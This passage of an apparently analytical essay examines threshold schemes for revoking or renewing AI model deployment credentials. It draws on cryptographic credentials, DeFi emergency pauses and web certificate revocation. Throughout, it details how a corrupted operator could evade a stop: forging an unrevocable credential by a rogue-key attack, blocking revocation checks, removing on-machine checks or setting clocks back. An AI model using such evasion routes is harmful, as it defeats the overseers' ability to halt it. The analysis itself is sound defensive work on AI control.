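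SD-BLS is about ten times slower than BBS+, a signature scheme common in privacy-preserving credentials. Roio and colleagues also timed creating and rebuilding shares for groups of 10 to 100 custodians, and each operation took less than 3.5 seconds at every group size tested. They regard rebuilding as the most urgent operation because a revocation may need to happen quickly. With five custodians, the computation would take far less time than getting three of them to agree.

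A more practical obstacle to adoption is that the European wallet rules require the holder's secret key to stay inside a phone's protected hardware, where neither Android nor iOS offers BLS keys. The authors suggest that an extended credential format might avoid this problem, because the existing protocols use the phone's key mainly to authenticate the holder.

### The dealer knows every revocation key

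Roio and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest dealer could publish revocation keys "collected during the process of credential issuance". The dealer would not need any custodian's help. A published key is valid however it was obtained, and a verifier cannot tell whether three custodians rebuilt it after a hearing or the dealer copied it from a database. The proofs that accompany the shares cannot rule out that the dealer kept a copy of the key.

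A single dealer that served a whole country could revoke everyone's credentials at once, and nobody could undo it. Roio and colleagues note that the dealing "can be easily automated", but then every revocation key would pass through a server. An intruder on that server would have the same power as a corrupted dealer.

The credential issuer may also know the keys. Somebody has to compute rev·H for the signature, and the phrase about collecting keys during issuance suggests that the issuer creates rev and passes it on. If so, the ministry in the example would know the number 7 from the day it issues the journalist's papers. It could publish the number without asking the court or the ombudsman, so the scheme would not restrain the ministry as intended.

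Verifiers could guard against a dealer who leaks rev by ignoring any revocation that arrives without three proofs of correct decryption. In Schoenmakers' scheme, producing these proofs requires the custodians' private keys, which the dealer does not have. But an ordinary threshold signature on the words "credential r is revoked" would give the same protection, with one key for all credentials and no secret number to leak. SD-BLS avoids signed announcements, but it requires trust in the dealer.

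The other remedy is to have no dealer. The five custodians could jointly create rev, without any of them learning it, and publish r. They could also produce the second half of the credential's signature without rebuilding rev. The court would use its share, 21, to compute 21·H, and the ministry and the ombudsman would use theirs to compute 12·H and 11·H. Multiplied by 3, −3 and 1, these points add up to 7·H, just as the shares add up to 7 with the same multipliers. The issuer would then add its own 10·H.

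This takes a lot of work for identity papers because every credential has its own revocation key. Each new driving licence would need a joint key generation among all five bodies, and one offline custodian could delay the licence. A frontier AI model might have only one deployment credential, or a few dozen if each data centre had its own. Generating those keys jointly would take very little work, so the dealer is much easier to avoid for AI models than for identity papers.

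### Rebuilding a number or a point

The description of how the custodians rebuild the key also has a gap. Roio and colleagues cite Schoenmakers for the secret sharing, but the SD-BLS revocation list needs the number 7, and custodians in Schoenmakers' basic scheme recover only 6⁷. Even if they agreed to revoke and decrypted their shares correctly, they would have nothing they could publish on the list.

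Roio and colleagues do not explain how they get from one to the other. They timed the rebuilding of shares, so their software evidently rebuilds something. When reporting those timings, they refer to "a verifiable secret sharing implementation", without the word "publicly". That description would fit a scheme in which the custodians receive ordinary numbers in private. Such a scheme would rebuild rev without difficulty, but outsiders could no longer check the shares. The project's repository does not settle which scheme they used. According to Ecosyste.ms, it consists mostly of TeX, the language in which they typeset the paper, and the README explains how to build the document.

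Other cryptographers have treated this as a real difficulty. Young and Yung considered using Schoenmakers' scheme to share the private key behind a given public key, as rev is behind r. They associate this with "double-decker" exponentiation, an older technique in which the exponent is itself a power. In *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing over Class Groups*, Cascudo and David observe that schemes of comparable efficiency rebuild only a function of the secret, whereas theirs rebuilds the secret itself. Their scheme also supports joint key generation without a dealer, so it could in principle solve both of SD-BLS's problems.

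In a simpler patch, the dealer would encrypt rev with a key derived from the point that the custodians can recover. The custodians would then decrypt rev and publish it. However, the proofs cover only the point, so a dealer who wanted to protect a friend could encrypt the wrong number. The custodians would discover this only when they tried to revoke the friend's credential and the number did not match r.

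The pairing offers a neater fix. If the custodians recovered rev·Q, where Q is a fixed point in the same group as H, they could publish that point as the revocation. Verifiers would then test whether e(rev·Q, G2) = e(Q, r), which holds only if rev·Q and r were computed from the same number, so the custodians would never need the number itself. Each entry on the list would require the verifier to compute a pairing, which is slower than a multiplication, and the modified scheme would need its own security proof. Still, this option suggests that the gap is specific to this design and not inherent in threshold revocation.

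### A credential that no custodian can revoke

A more serious weakness is that, in the check Roio and colleagues describe, the verifier takes r from the holder and adds it to the issuer's public key without verifying who made r.

Suppose a forger wants a credential from the issuer whose private key is 10. The forger knows only the issuer's public key, pk. The forger picks a number, say 5, computes r = 5·G2 − pk, hashes any statement to a point H and uses 5·H as the signature. The verifier adds pk to r, which leaves 5·G2. The signature matches 5·G2, so the verifier accepts a credential that the issuer has never seen.

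This is called a rogue-key attack, a standard hazard when a verifier adds up public keys that different parties supply. Here it also prevents revocation. The revocation key for the forged credential would be 5 − 10, or 18 modulo 23, which the forger cannot compute without the issuer's private key. The dealer never split the revocation key into shares, so even if all five custodians agreed to revoke the credential, they could not publish a number that matched it.

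Unless the software makes a further check that the paper leaves out, a dishonest holder can escape revocation by the quorum. SD-BLS addresses the risk of states persecuting journalists, so this problem may have seemed remote. But a corrupted AI operator would have an obvious reason to write its own deployment credential and present it to the chips or the hosting company.

The issuer could fix this fairly simply by signing r together with the statement, using its own key alone, and verifiers could reject any r without that signature. A better check would use the dealer's published data. If the dealer computes its commitments from G2, the commitment to the secret is r itself, so a verifier could refuse any credential whose r did not appear in the public record next to a valid set of encrypted shares. The verifier would then know, before granting anything, that the custodians could revoke the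 credential. This would stop forgers, and it would also stop a corrupted issuer from quietly giving a favoured holder a genuine credential that nobody could revoke.

Roio and colleagues acknowledge that SD-BLS may be vulnerable to quantum computers. An attacker with one could compute rev from any r that a holder had shown, then revoke that holder's credential without a share or the dealer's help.

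### Other ways to restrain a revoker

A quorum is one way to keep a powerful party from abusing a revocation system. Another is to make every use of the system visible to the public. *PAPR* (Brorsson, David and colleagues, 2023) does this for anonymous credentials, which let people prove that they are entitled to something without revealing who they are. An authority can ask to revoke a user's anonymity, for example after a crime. An SD-BLS quorum instead revokes the credential itself.

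In PAPR, each user divides their identity among a randomly selected committee. The authority does not know who the members are, so it can reach them only by posting a request on a public bulletin board, where auditors can see it. Unmasking thousands of people would require thousands of these requests, which makes the system poorly suited to secret mass surveillance.

Hiding the custodians would have some appeal for AI models too, because an operator can't bribe or threaten people it can't identify. But the public couldn't check whether hidden custodians were competent or independent of the operator, and a company would have good reason to object to strangers holding the power to shut it down. PAPR's public request would be easier to adopt. If every proposal to stop a model had to appear on a public board before custodians could act on it, it would be harder to arrange a wrongful stop in secret,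 though the operator would also get advance warning of a justified one.

Pankova and Vakarjuk (2025), in *Credential Revocation Assisted by a Covertly Corrupted Server*, rely on a single server. They accept that short-lived credentials can replace revocation but find them inconvenient in some cases, so they propose a separate service that can revoke credentials at any time. The server may be covertly corrupted, meaning that whoever controls it is willing to cheat but afraid of being caught. A June 2026 revision extends the security proof to attackers who corrupt users, issuers or verifiers while the system is running. The proof assumes that any corruption of the server, or of the judge who hears complaints about it, exists from the start.

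In *PRETTINESS*, Vakarjuk and Pankova (2026) also use a revocation service of this kind, as part of a larger system for managing identity papers. For example, police who need to revoke a driving licence contact the issuer, which sends a revocation request to the server. The server could conceal the revocation, so that a car-hire desk kept accepting the licence. But the party that requested the revocation and the desk that did not see it can together prove to a judge that the server cheated. Vakarjuk and Pankova assume that the server will not cheat if such a proof is possible, which they consider reasonable for an institution that cares about its reputation.

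They are concerned about a revocation that never reaches the verifier, which a quorum of custodians does not prevent. Their remedy is weak because it works only afterwards. The revoker and the verifier first have to compare what each has seen, and then somebody has to persuade a judge. For a driving licence, a few days' delay may be tolerable. But if a server hid the revocation of a dangerous AI model, whoever corrupted the server might already have got what they wanted by the time a court heard the case. If a government had ordered the concealment, damage to the server's reputation might matter little.

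*Coconut* (Sonnino, Al-Bassam and colleagues, 2018) applies a threshold to issuing credentials rather than revoking them, so no single authority can issue one. The user sends a request to several authorities, each of which returns a partial credential, and combines enough of these into a complete one. The threshold must be more than half the authorities, so a group of five would need at least three. The authorities do not have to coordinate after the initial setup, and they can sign private information without seeing it.

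Coconut avoids two of SD-BLS's difficulties. A corrupted minority of authorities cannot forge credentials, and the authorities can generate their keys jointly, without a dealer. They do this once for all credentials, whereas SD-BLS without a dealer would require it for each one. Adding or removing an authority is more awkward, because the authorities must generate the keys again. In tests, a verifier took about 10 milliseconds to check a credential, and collecting its parts from ten authorities around the world took about 600 milliseconds.

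Sonnino and colleagues designed Coconut for uses such as anonymous payments and electronic petitions, but its threshold issuance would also suit a licence that needs regular renewal. If an AI model needed a new credential every day from three of five custodians, any three could end its permission by declining to sign. They would not have to rebuild a secret or publish a list, and the operator could not avoid revocation by inventing its own r. However, at least three custodians would have to be available every day, because the model would also stop if three were offline.

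## What a threshold protects against: wrongful stops and blocked stops

Custodians can stop an AI model by signing a revocation. Alternatively, the model can require a renewal licence every day, which lets custodians stop it by declining to sign. A high threshold means that more custodians must sign in either case. This makes a wrongful stop harder under revocation, but easier under renewal, because fewer custodians need to withhold their signatures to stop the model.

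### How many custodians each failure takes

Suppose k of n custodians must sign to stop a model. A wrongful stop requires k corrupted custodians, because honest ones won't sign without good cause. A justified stop is blocked if n − k + 1 custodians refuse to sign or can't be reached, since fewer than k are then left to sign. In the three-of-five group, the stop can still go ahead after two refusals, but not after three.

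If k custodians must sign to renew a model's licence, the numbers swap. It then takes k corrupted custodians to keep a model running when it should stop, but only n − k + 1 refusals to stop one wrongfully. The table gives the number of custodians needed to cause each failure.

| Threshold | Vote to stop: wrongful stop | Vote to stop: blocked stop | Vote to renew: wrongful stop | Vote to renew: blocked stop |
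|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under either kind of vote, the two numbers add up to n + 1, so a group of fixed size can make one failure harder only by making the other easier. To prevent f corrupted custodians from causing either failure, a group needs at least 2f + 1 members and a threshold of f + 1, which is three-of-five for two corrupted custodians and four-of-seven for three. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2018), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, warn against the misconception that "a higher threshold directly means higher security", because a design that strengthens one security property may weaken another.

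Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for industrial plants do the same calculation with sensors. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, gives the example of five sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. Two false alarms are enough to stop the plant needlessly, so at least four sensors must be free of false alarms to prevent this. The plant misses a real emergency only if at least four sensors fail to signal it. This calculation is easy to get wrong, and Ye found that an industry technical report had used the wrong formula for a two-of-four arrangement.

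### If each custodian has a 10% chance of being corrupted

Suppose each custodian in a three-of-five group is corrupted with probability 10%, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three corrupted custodians out of five, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², for a total of 0.81%. Including the chance of four or five corrupted custodians brings this to 0.86%. This is the chance that the group contains enough corrupted custodians to cause a wrongful stop, if they all want one, or to block a justified stop. With a single custodian, the chance of either would be 10%.

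A five-of-seven vote to stop has a 0.02% chance of a wrongful stop and a 2.6% chance of a blocked one. Despite having two more custodians, this group is three times as likely as the three-of-five group to block a justified stop. If five of seven votes were needed to renew instead, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 2.6% and the chance of a blocked one 0.02%. If the seven custodians lowered their threshold to four, each failure would have a probability of about 0.3%. A three-of-three vote to stop has a 0.1% chance of a wrongful stop and a 27% chance of a blocked one.

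Absent custodians make it matter whether the group votes to stop or to renew, even in a three-of-five group, where three custodians can either pass a vote or block it. If honest custodians are also unreachable 10% of the time, each custodian has a 19% chance of failing to sign, and the chance that at least three fail to sign is 5.1%. That is the chance of a blocked stop when the vote is to stop, or of a wrongful stop when the vote is to renew. With renewal votes, the custodians run part of that risk at every renewal. Even if all five were honest, a daily licence would lapse about three times a year if each of them were unreachable one day in ten.

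Assuming independence makes every group here look more reliable than it is, since real custodians may share a government, a supplier or an employer. Ye notes that in shutdown systems that need at least two sensors to agree, independent failures coincide so rarely that engineers can ignore them and count only failures with a common cause.

### An operator that holds a share

The operator may hold a share itself, for instance because it also developed the model. It will refuse to sign a stop, but the other n − 1 custodians can still reach the threshold k unless k equals n, so the operator has a veto only where the rule requires unanimity. It will always sign a renewal, but it can renew its own licence alone only if k is 1.

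A corrupted operator still benefits from holding a share, because it then needs fewer accomplices. In a three-of-five vote to stop, it can block the stop with two of the other four custodians, and the chance that at least two of those four are corrupted is 5.2%. In a five-of-seven vote to stop, it needs two of the other six, and the chance is 11%. If five of the seven had to vote to renew instead, the operator would need four of the other six to keep the model running, and the chance would be 0.13%. Where the operator is the main suspect, a high threshold is much safer for renewals than for revocations, though the simplest precaution is to give the operator no share.

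The US Air Force uses a threshold to guard against both a rogue actor and a lone veto. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that a Minuteman III missile launches only after two separate crews have each sent a launch vote. If one launch centre tries to prevent an authorised launch, several others can override it.

### Vetoing a stop and ignoring one

A threshold below n prevents one operator from vetoing the custodians' decision, but it has no effect on whether the operator complies with it.

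If the operator holds one of five shares and loses the vote four to one, it can keep the model running on its machines by doing nothing. In the missile system, by contrast, a crew that disagrees can't prevent a launch, because the launch votes go directly to the missile.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction between institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on a stop, and technical control, which is whether anyone can stop the system. A quorum organises the decision, but for AI agents the technical part seems to be missing more often. *The Law of Stop* reports an analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models coded under a protocol fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the models also coded whether legal authority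 or technical capacity was missing. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for agents and for physical harms. More custodians or a better threshold would not have helped where the technical means were missing. *The Law of Stop* also warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

Switching from revocations to renewals doesn't solve the problem either. Under a renewal rule, a licence expires if the custodians are silent, but an operator can ignore an expired licence as easily as a revocation unless something it doesn't control, such as a licensed chip, stops working without a valid licence.

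SD-BLS (Roio and colleagues) uses a threshold to protect a credential's holder from a corrupted issuer. An AI operator is in the holder's position, so the same threshold would protect it from a corrupted regulator or a hostile foreign government. This protection is worth having, and operators may refuse to accept any stop mechanism without it. But a corrupted operator would benefit from a higher threshold. During negotiations over the rules, it could argue that a stop should require six of seven custodians' votes as a safeguard against abuse. Any two friendly custodians could then block every stop.

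The threshold also offers some protection against blocked stops. If a single regulator could order the stop, a corrupted operator would have to bribe or intimidate only that regulator to prevent it. With a three-of-five group, it would have to do the same to three custodians. An operator that couldn't prevent a valid order might still disobey it.

### Few to pause, many to resume

The custodians could set different thresholds for stopping a model and restarting it. One or two custodians could pause it immediately, with more signatures required to resume. The main advantage is speed. The best evidence about speed comes from decentralised finance, where financial services run as programs on a blockchain and many have an emergency pause.

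Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, studied 52 interventions with verifiable timing. Small fixed groups of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an attack, delegated councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and full votes took days to weeks. The lending service Liqwid has two ways to pause. If its price data fail, its core team can halt part of the service within 5 to 15 minutes with a single signature. A separate group can pause with four signatures.

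Elem and Talmon give a containment success of 38% for the small groups and 54% for councils, so speed did not guarantee success. The comparison is weak evidence that councils are better, because there were only nine council cases and the two kinds of group may have faced different attacks. It does suggest that a quorum of custodians could act within an hour or two if its members were prepared.

These services often have separate rules for pausing and resuming. Gauntlet, a firm that advises them on risk, describes a "pause guardian", usually a community group with shared keys, that can switch off functions such as borrowing. Only the ordinary governance process can switch them back on. The lending service Euler lost $197 million in March 2023, when nobody had the power to pause it immediately. Euler's documentation now describes separate roles for pausing and unpausing, and holders of the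 unpausing role can restore the service after a false alarm.

The number of custodians needed to resume a model should be no more than the total number of custodians minus the number needed to pause it. Suppose two of five custodians can pause a model and four must sign to resume it. Two corrupted custodians can pause the model and then make the stop permanent by refusing to sign, since only three others remain. The chance that at least two of the five are corrupted is 8.1%, nearly ten times the chance of a wrongful stop under a plain three-of-five rule. If three signatures were enough to resume, the three honest custodians could lift the pause.

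Even then, the two corrupted custodians could pause the model again as soon as it restarted. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) describes a remedy called a safe pause. Any one trustee of a digital token can freeze all transactions, but the freeze ends automatically at a deadline, and nobody can impose another until a waiting period has passed. If a pause lasted one day and the waiting period were 30 days, trustees could freeze the system for at most one day in 31.

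This remedy suits a token better than an AI model with a corrupted operator, because the operator could wait out the pause unless a larger quorum agreed to a longer stop before the deadline. The operator could also ask a friendly custodian to pause the model on a quiet day, when a pause would disrupt little, making the emergency pause unavailable for the next month. Giving each custodian a separate waiting period would prevent this, but five custodians could then impose five pauses in a row.

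A low threshold makes wrongful pauses easier. If any one of five custodians can pause a model, there is a 41% chance that a corrupted custodian can pause it. Industrial experience suggests that false alarms cause harm beyond lost output. According to Ye, staff can make dangerous mistakes while restarting the plant, and operators who no longer trust a safeguard may bypass it, sometimes permanently. An AI operator subjected to several baseless pauses would have reasonable grounds to demand that the whole mechanism be removed.

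Someone may also profit from a stop. MakerDAO, a blockchain service that issues a currency called DAI, let a minority of its token holders shut it down by destroying enough of their tokens. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* describes an attacker who borrows 110,000 tokens, sells them at $1,500 each, triggers the shutdown, and buys them back at $75, for a gain of about $157 million. Triggering the shutdown means destroying 150,000 tokens worth $225 million, so the attacker loses about $68 million overall. The threshold had previously been 100,000 tokens, and token holders voted on whether to raise it in MakerDAO's poll *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold* (2022). At 100,000 tokens, the attacker would have made a profit of nearly $7 million under the same assumptions.

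The analysis also warns that a state-backed attacker might not care about the cost, and that in a genuine emergency honest holders would do better to sell their tokens than to destroy them. It suggests considering whether to disable the mechanism altogether. The renamed service's documentation, Sky's *Emergency Shutdown*, now lists the module as deprecated. Elem and Talmon take this as a sign of how hard such a mechanism is to maintain, given the risk of malicious triggering and the immense cost of unwinding everyone's positions. Custodians of an AI model would not have to destroy anything to vote for a stop, so a custodian that worked for a rival developer, or could bet against the operator's shares, would have a motive to vote for a wrongful stop and almost nothing to lose.

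The power to pause does harm even if nobody uses it, because its existence reduces trust. Elem and Talmon include this loss of trust when they estimate the expected harm of an emergency power. For each kind of incident, they add the damage done before containment to the disruption that the intervention causes, and multiply the sum by the incident's probability. They then add these results to the loss of trust, which they caution nobody can measure with much confidence. The Department of War's fear that Anthropic might disable its model during an operation is an example of this lost trust, and a rule that let any single custodian disable the model would increase that fear.

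A low threshold does not ensure that anyone acts, either. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, which is a one-of-n rule with a very large n. *The Law of Stop* describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. If each rider had decided independently, such a long delay would have been very unlikely. Custodians who can each act alone may similarly wait for one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues give a more encouraging example from Toyota, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line and nobody may punish them for it. A custodian that depended on the operator for revenue or access would need similar protection before it used a power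 to pause on its own.

On balance, a low threshold for pausing makes sense when damage grows by the hour and a pause can be reversed with little harm. A chatbot might meet both conditions. A model in the middle of a military operation or running part of a hospital could not be paused and restarted so safely, and there two of five custodians may be the lowest reasonable threshold for a pause.

### A test of signed halts for AI agents

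Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built and tested software that estimates how far an AI agent's behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline and automatically halts the agent if the drift persists. After a halt, k of n people must sign a decision to resume, to deny the action, or to change the baseline. Because people vote only after the agent has been halted, the arrangement is closer to a vote to renew than to a vote to stop.

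The test of multiple signatures used three invented key holders, Alice, Bob and Carol, and seven scenarios of 1,000 decisions each. The software accepted all 3,000 decisions in the three scenarios where every required signature was present, with thresholds of one, two and three. It rejected all 2,000 decisions in the two scenarios that were one signature short. It also rejected all 1,000 decisions that combined Alice's real signature with a forgery of Bob's, and all 1,000 that counted Alice's signature twice.

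All 7,000 results were as expected, which is good evidence that the software counts signatures correctly. Repeating each scenario 1,000 times adds little, because the check works the same way each time. In every accepted case, all the custodians signed (one of one, two of two or three of three), so the experiment never tested a quorum acting without an absent or unwilling member. A threshold differs from unanimity in that situation, which is also the one that matters if a custodian is protecting the operator.

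The experiment does not test an operator that resists. Fernandez proves that someone with full access to the agent's software, but without the signing keys, cannot forge an approval. But an operator with that access could delete the check and let the agent continue without one. The paper acknowledges this limit, calling the system "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". Its proof that every halt ends in either an automatic recovery or a signed decision applies only while the software follows the protocol.

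This system records who decided what better than the threshold signatures described earlier. A threshold signature looks like one person's signature, so an outsider cannot tell which custodians took part. Here each custodian signs separately. If three custodians approved a model that later did serious harm, a court could see their names. The operator could also see them, and would know whom to reward or threaten.

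In another test, Fernandez submitted one valid approval 1,000 times. When the software checked only that the approval was less than 300 seconds old, it accepted all 1,000 copies. When it also kept a list of used approvals, it accepted the first copy and rejected the other 999. A renewal licence would need both checks, and the list would have to be stored where the operator could not erase it.

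## Who checks the revocation, and what happens if nobody does

The holder of a revoked credential still has the signed file, and the issuer's signature on it still verifies. For website certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the right site, APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that the only record of a revocation is an entry in a separate list. If the issuer deleted that entry, the certificate would work as before. Revocation therefore works only if somebody else checks the list and refuses the credential.

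Verifiers can't rely on a credential's holder to tell them it has been revoked. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) assumes that holders will not disclose their own revocations, because doing so is against their interest. A corrupted AI operator has the same incentive to hide a revocation.

The web has tested this problem on a larger scale than any identity scheme. A certificate authority is the issuer, the website is the holder, and the visitor's browser is the verifier. The authority usually revokes a certificate because someone has stolen the website's private key and could impersonate the site. Like a corrupted operator, the thief wants to keep using a credential the issuer has withdrawn.

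### Lists, queries and expiry dates

The oldest method is a revocation list. The certificate authority regularly publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, and the browser downloads the list and checks whether a site's certificate is on it. In April 2026, APNIC retrieved one such list from Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority. It had 1,562 entries, and the next list was due nine days later, so a browser that stored it could accept a newly revoked certificate for up to nine days. A browser that skips the check can't tell a revoked certificate from any other. If the network is down, the browser has only an old list or none.

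The status bitstrings used for identity credentials are a more compact kind of list. Plasencia and Watanabe estimate that the string for a million credentials is 125 kilobytes, or 8 kilobytes compressed. Because the verifier downloads the whole string, the issuer does not learn which credential the verifier is checking. A bitstring otherwise fails in the same ways as a list, and a verifier using a stored copy cannot detect a new revocation until its next download.

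With an online query, the browser requests the status of a single certificate from the authority and receives a signed answer. These answers are often not fresh either. According to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), industry rules let an authority issue answers that stay valid for 8 hours to 10 days.

If a browser asks the certificate authority whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it can refuse the certificate (a hard fail) or accept it (a soft fail). With a hard fail, an outage at the authority can make every website it has certified unreachable. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012). Anyone who controls the visitor's connection can block the query and get a revoked certificate accepted.

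A website can also fetch the signed answer itself and send it along with its certificate, which is called stapling. Some certificates contain an instruction to refuse them if no answer is attached, so the holder must keep proving that nobody has revoked the certificate. A thief can still attach an answer from before the revocation until that answer expires. *ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for identity credentials, where the holder proves that its credential was not revoked in a version of the registry that the verifier chooses. Its threat model leaves out late updates and unavailable servers, so the verifier still has to decide what to do when it can't get a recent version.

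In the simplest check, the verifier compares the credential's expiry date with its own clock. The verifier needs no revocation list or network connection, but the holder must connect to collect its next credential before the old one expires.

Under a soft fail, a revoked credential keeps working if the connection used to check it is cut. An AI operator controls the network in its own building, so it could defeat a soft-fail check there by disconnecting it. If the operator's permission had to be renewed instead, cutting the connection would only ensure that the permission ran out.

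### How often browsers checked

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system against 244 arrangements of certificates. With default settings, no browser both checked every revocation and refused certificates whose status it could not determine. No mobile browser checked at all. Two Android browsers requested a stapled revocation status but accepted the certificate even when the status was "revoked". Chrome relied on a short list that Google compiled and distributed. The list contained 0.35% of the revocations that Liu and colleagues found.

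They also analysed internet scans from the company Rapid7. Certificate authorities had revoked almost 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting. Much of this may have been neglect, but it shows that a holder can easily keep using a certificate after it has been revoked.

Browser makers had understandable reasons for accepting certificates when a revocation check got no answer. A browser that refuses a page looks broken if a rival loads it, and browser makers did not want their reputation to depend on servers run by many separate authorities. The checks were also slow. Langley gave a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Liu and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which website administrators saw no need to revoke because browsers rarely checked, and browser makers saw no need to check because administrators rarely revoked.

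Measurements from 2022 and 2023 were little better. *Revocation Speedrun* (2023) reports that the web could detect and revoke a fraudulent certificate within 6.5 hours on average, using public logs of newly issued certificates. But about 83% of the browsers and other client programs observed ignored a certificate's status, and every browser studied still accepted a certificate when it couldn't get its status. Among the clients that did check, an attacker could use stapling to make 35% accept a revoked certificate.

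This result is discouraging for threshold revocation. A quorum of custodians would make the authorities' part of the process, deciding to revoke and publishing the decision, harder to corrupt. But that part took hours and mostly worked, and most of the failures came afterwards, at the verifiers.

Better engineering can fix some of this. Firefox now keeps a compressed record of all revocations on the user's device, so an attacker has no query to block when the user opens a page. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes Firefox as the only browser with a fast and comprehensive check that doesn't reveal which sites people visit. Keeping the record up to date takes about 300 kilobytes a day, according to Mozilla. Chrome, which has 80% of the market according to APNIC, still uses a selective list. APNIC examined that list with a public tool and found 1,081 entries, fewer than in the single list from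 Let's Encrypt.

### Certificates that run out

Langley had proposed a different solution in ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011). Certificates would last only a few days, and to revoke one, an authority would "just stop renewing it". The browser would not need any new information, because it already checks the expiry date. An authority could also be offline for six hours without anyone noticing.

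The industry has since moved slowly in this direction. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. Zacharopoulos (2025), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*, recorded 25 of the 30 votes from certificate authorities in favour. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029, according to the schedule in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*.

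Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change, argues in *Voting Period Begins* (2025) that revocation is unreliable because several parties have to act before it has any effect. Authorities do not consistently revoke on time, even when the rules set a deadline. He calls expiry dates and their enforcement "incredibly reliable".

Authorities are also abandoning online queries. Let's Encrypt switched off its query service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because Let's Encrypt could see from each query which website somebody was visiting, and a government could have forced it to keep records. According to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025), Google's certificate authority postponed ending its own service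 from 2025 to May 2026 because some customers needed more time.

Langley's proposal became generally available in January 2026, when McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that any Let's Encrypt customer could choose certificates that last 160 hours. Few seem to have done so. In July 2026, Let's Encrypt stated in *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days.

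APNIC doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes from 90 days to 45 improves security much, since attackers now do their damage in minutes. Likewise, a 45-day renewable licence would be of little use against an AI model that could do serious harm in an afternoon.

Short-lived credentials have to be renewed constantly. A website needs about 55 certificates a year if each lasts 160 hours, compared with about four if each lasts 90 days. For a million identity credentials, Plasencia and Watanabe give an illustrative computing cost of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for daily reissue and $10 to $50 a month for a bitstring. For a handful of AI deployments, the computing would cost almost nothing, but it would be difficult to get three of five custodians to sign every day.

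Accidental lapses become much rarer if each licence lasts longer than the interval between signings. The daily licence in the earlier example lapsed about three times a year, because each custodian was unreachable one day in ten. If each licence lasted two days and the custodians still tried to sign a new one every day, it would lapse only when they failed two days in a row, about once in 38 years. This assumes that a failure on one day does not make another more likely on the next, which would not hold during a war or a long network outage. However, a corrupted operator could keep running for up to two days after the custodians stopped signing.

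The custodians would also have to refuse to sign licences in advance. An operator might reasonably ask for a month of licences to cover a holiday period, but custodians who agreed could not stop the model during that month by withholding their signatures.

Chotkan and colleagues object that short credential lifetimes give issuers too much power, because an issuer can end a credential by not renewing it. A threshold partly addresses this, since a three-of-five licence lapses only if at least three custodians don't renew it.

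### An operator that shows its credential to nobody

A thief who uses a stolen website key still depends on visitors' browsers, any of which could reject the site's certificate. An operator with its own chips and a readable copy of the weights can run the model without any verifier accepting its credential.

If the operator installs a revocation check on its own machines, it can also remove the check. Microsoft's *Understanding Certificate Revocation Checks* (2011) describes a similar check in Windows, which could find out whether an authority had revoked the certificate behind a downloaded program's signature. The user could switch this check off in the settings. This design suits people who want protection from malicious software, but it does not restrain an owner who wants to run the program. The operator could also get around an expiry date if the check relies on a clock that the operator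 can set back.

A quorum's decision can therefore stop an operator only if an enforcement point outside the operator's control applies it. The enforcement point must also control something the operator needs, or its refusal will make no difference. Finally, it must refuse when it can't get the credential's revocation status, because otherwise the operator can keep the model running by blocking the revocation notice. Browsers met the first two requirements, since the thief needed them and did not control them, but they failed the third because they accepted certificates when the revocation check got no response.

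There are four main candidates for AI models:

- A chip could stop working unless it had recently received a licence signed by the custodians.
- A key service could release the key to encrypted weights only to a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor meant to keep its contents from the machine's owner.
- A hosting company could cut off the machines that it rents to the operator.
- Customers could stop using the model, and the websites, banks and software services that its agents connect to could turn them away.

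Customers are the easiest of these to recruit because they need no new hardware and already have the right to stop buying. However, they can only refuse to deal with the model and cannot turn it off.

### What customers can stop

In a workable version, the operator would attach its current renewal licence to every connection, much as a website staples a certificate status response. The customer's software would check the custodians' signature and the date, and refuse the connection if the licence was missing or out of date. If the custodians decided not to renew, they would not have to notify anyone, because the customer's software would detect that the licence had expired.

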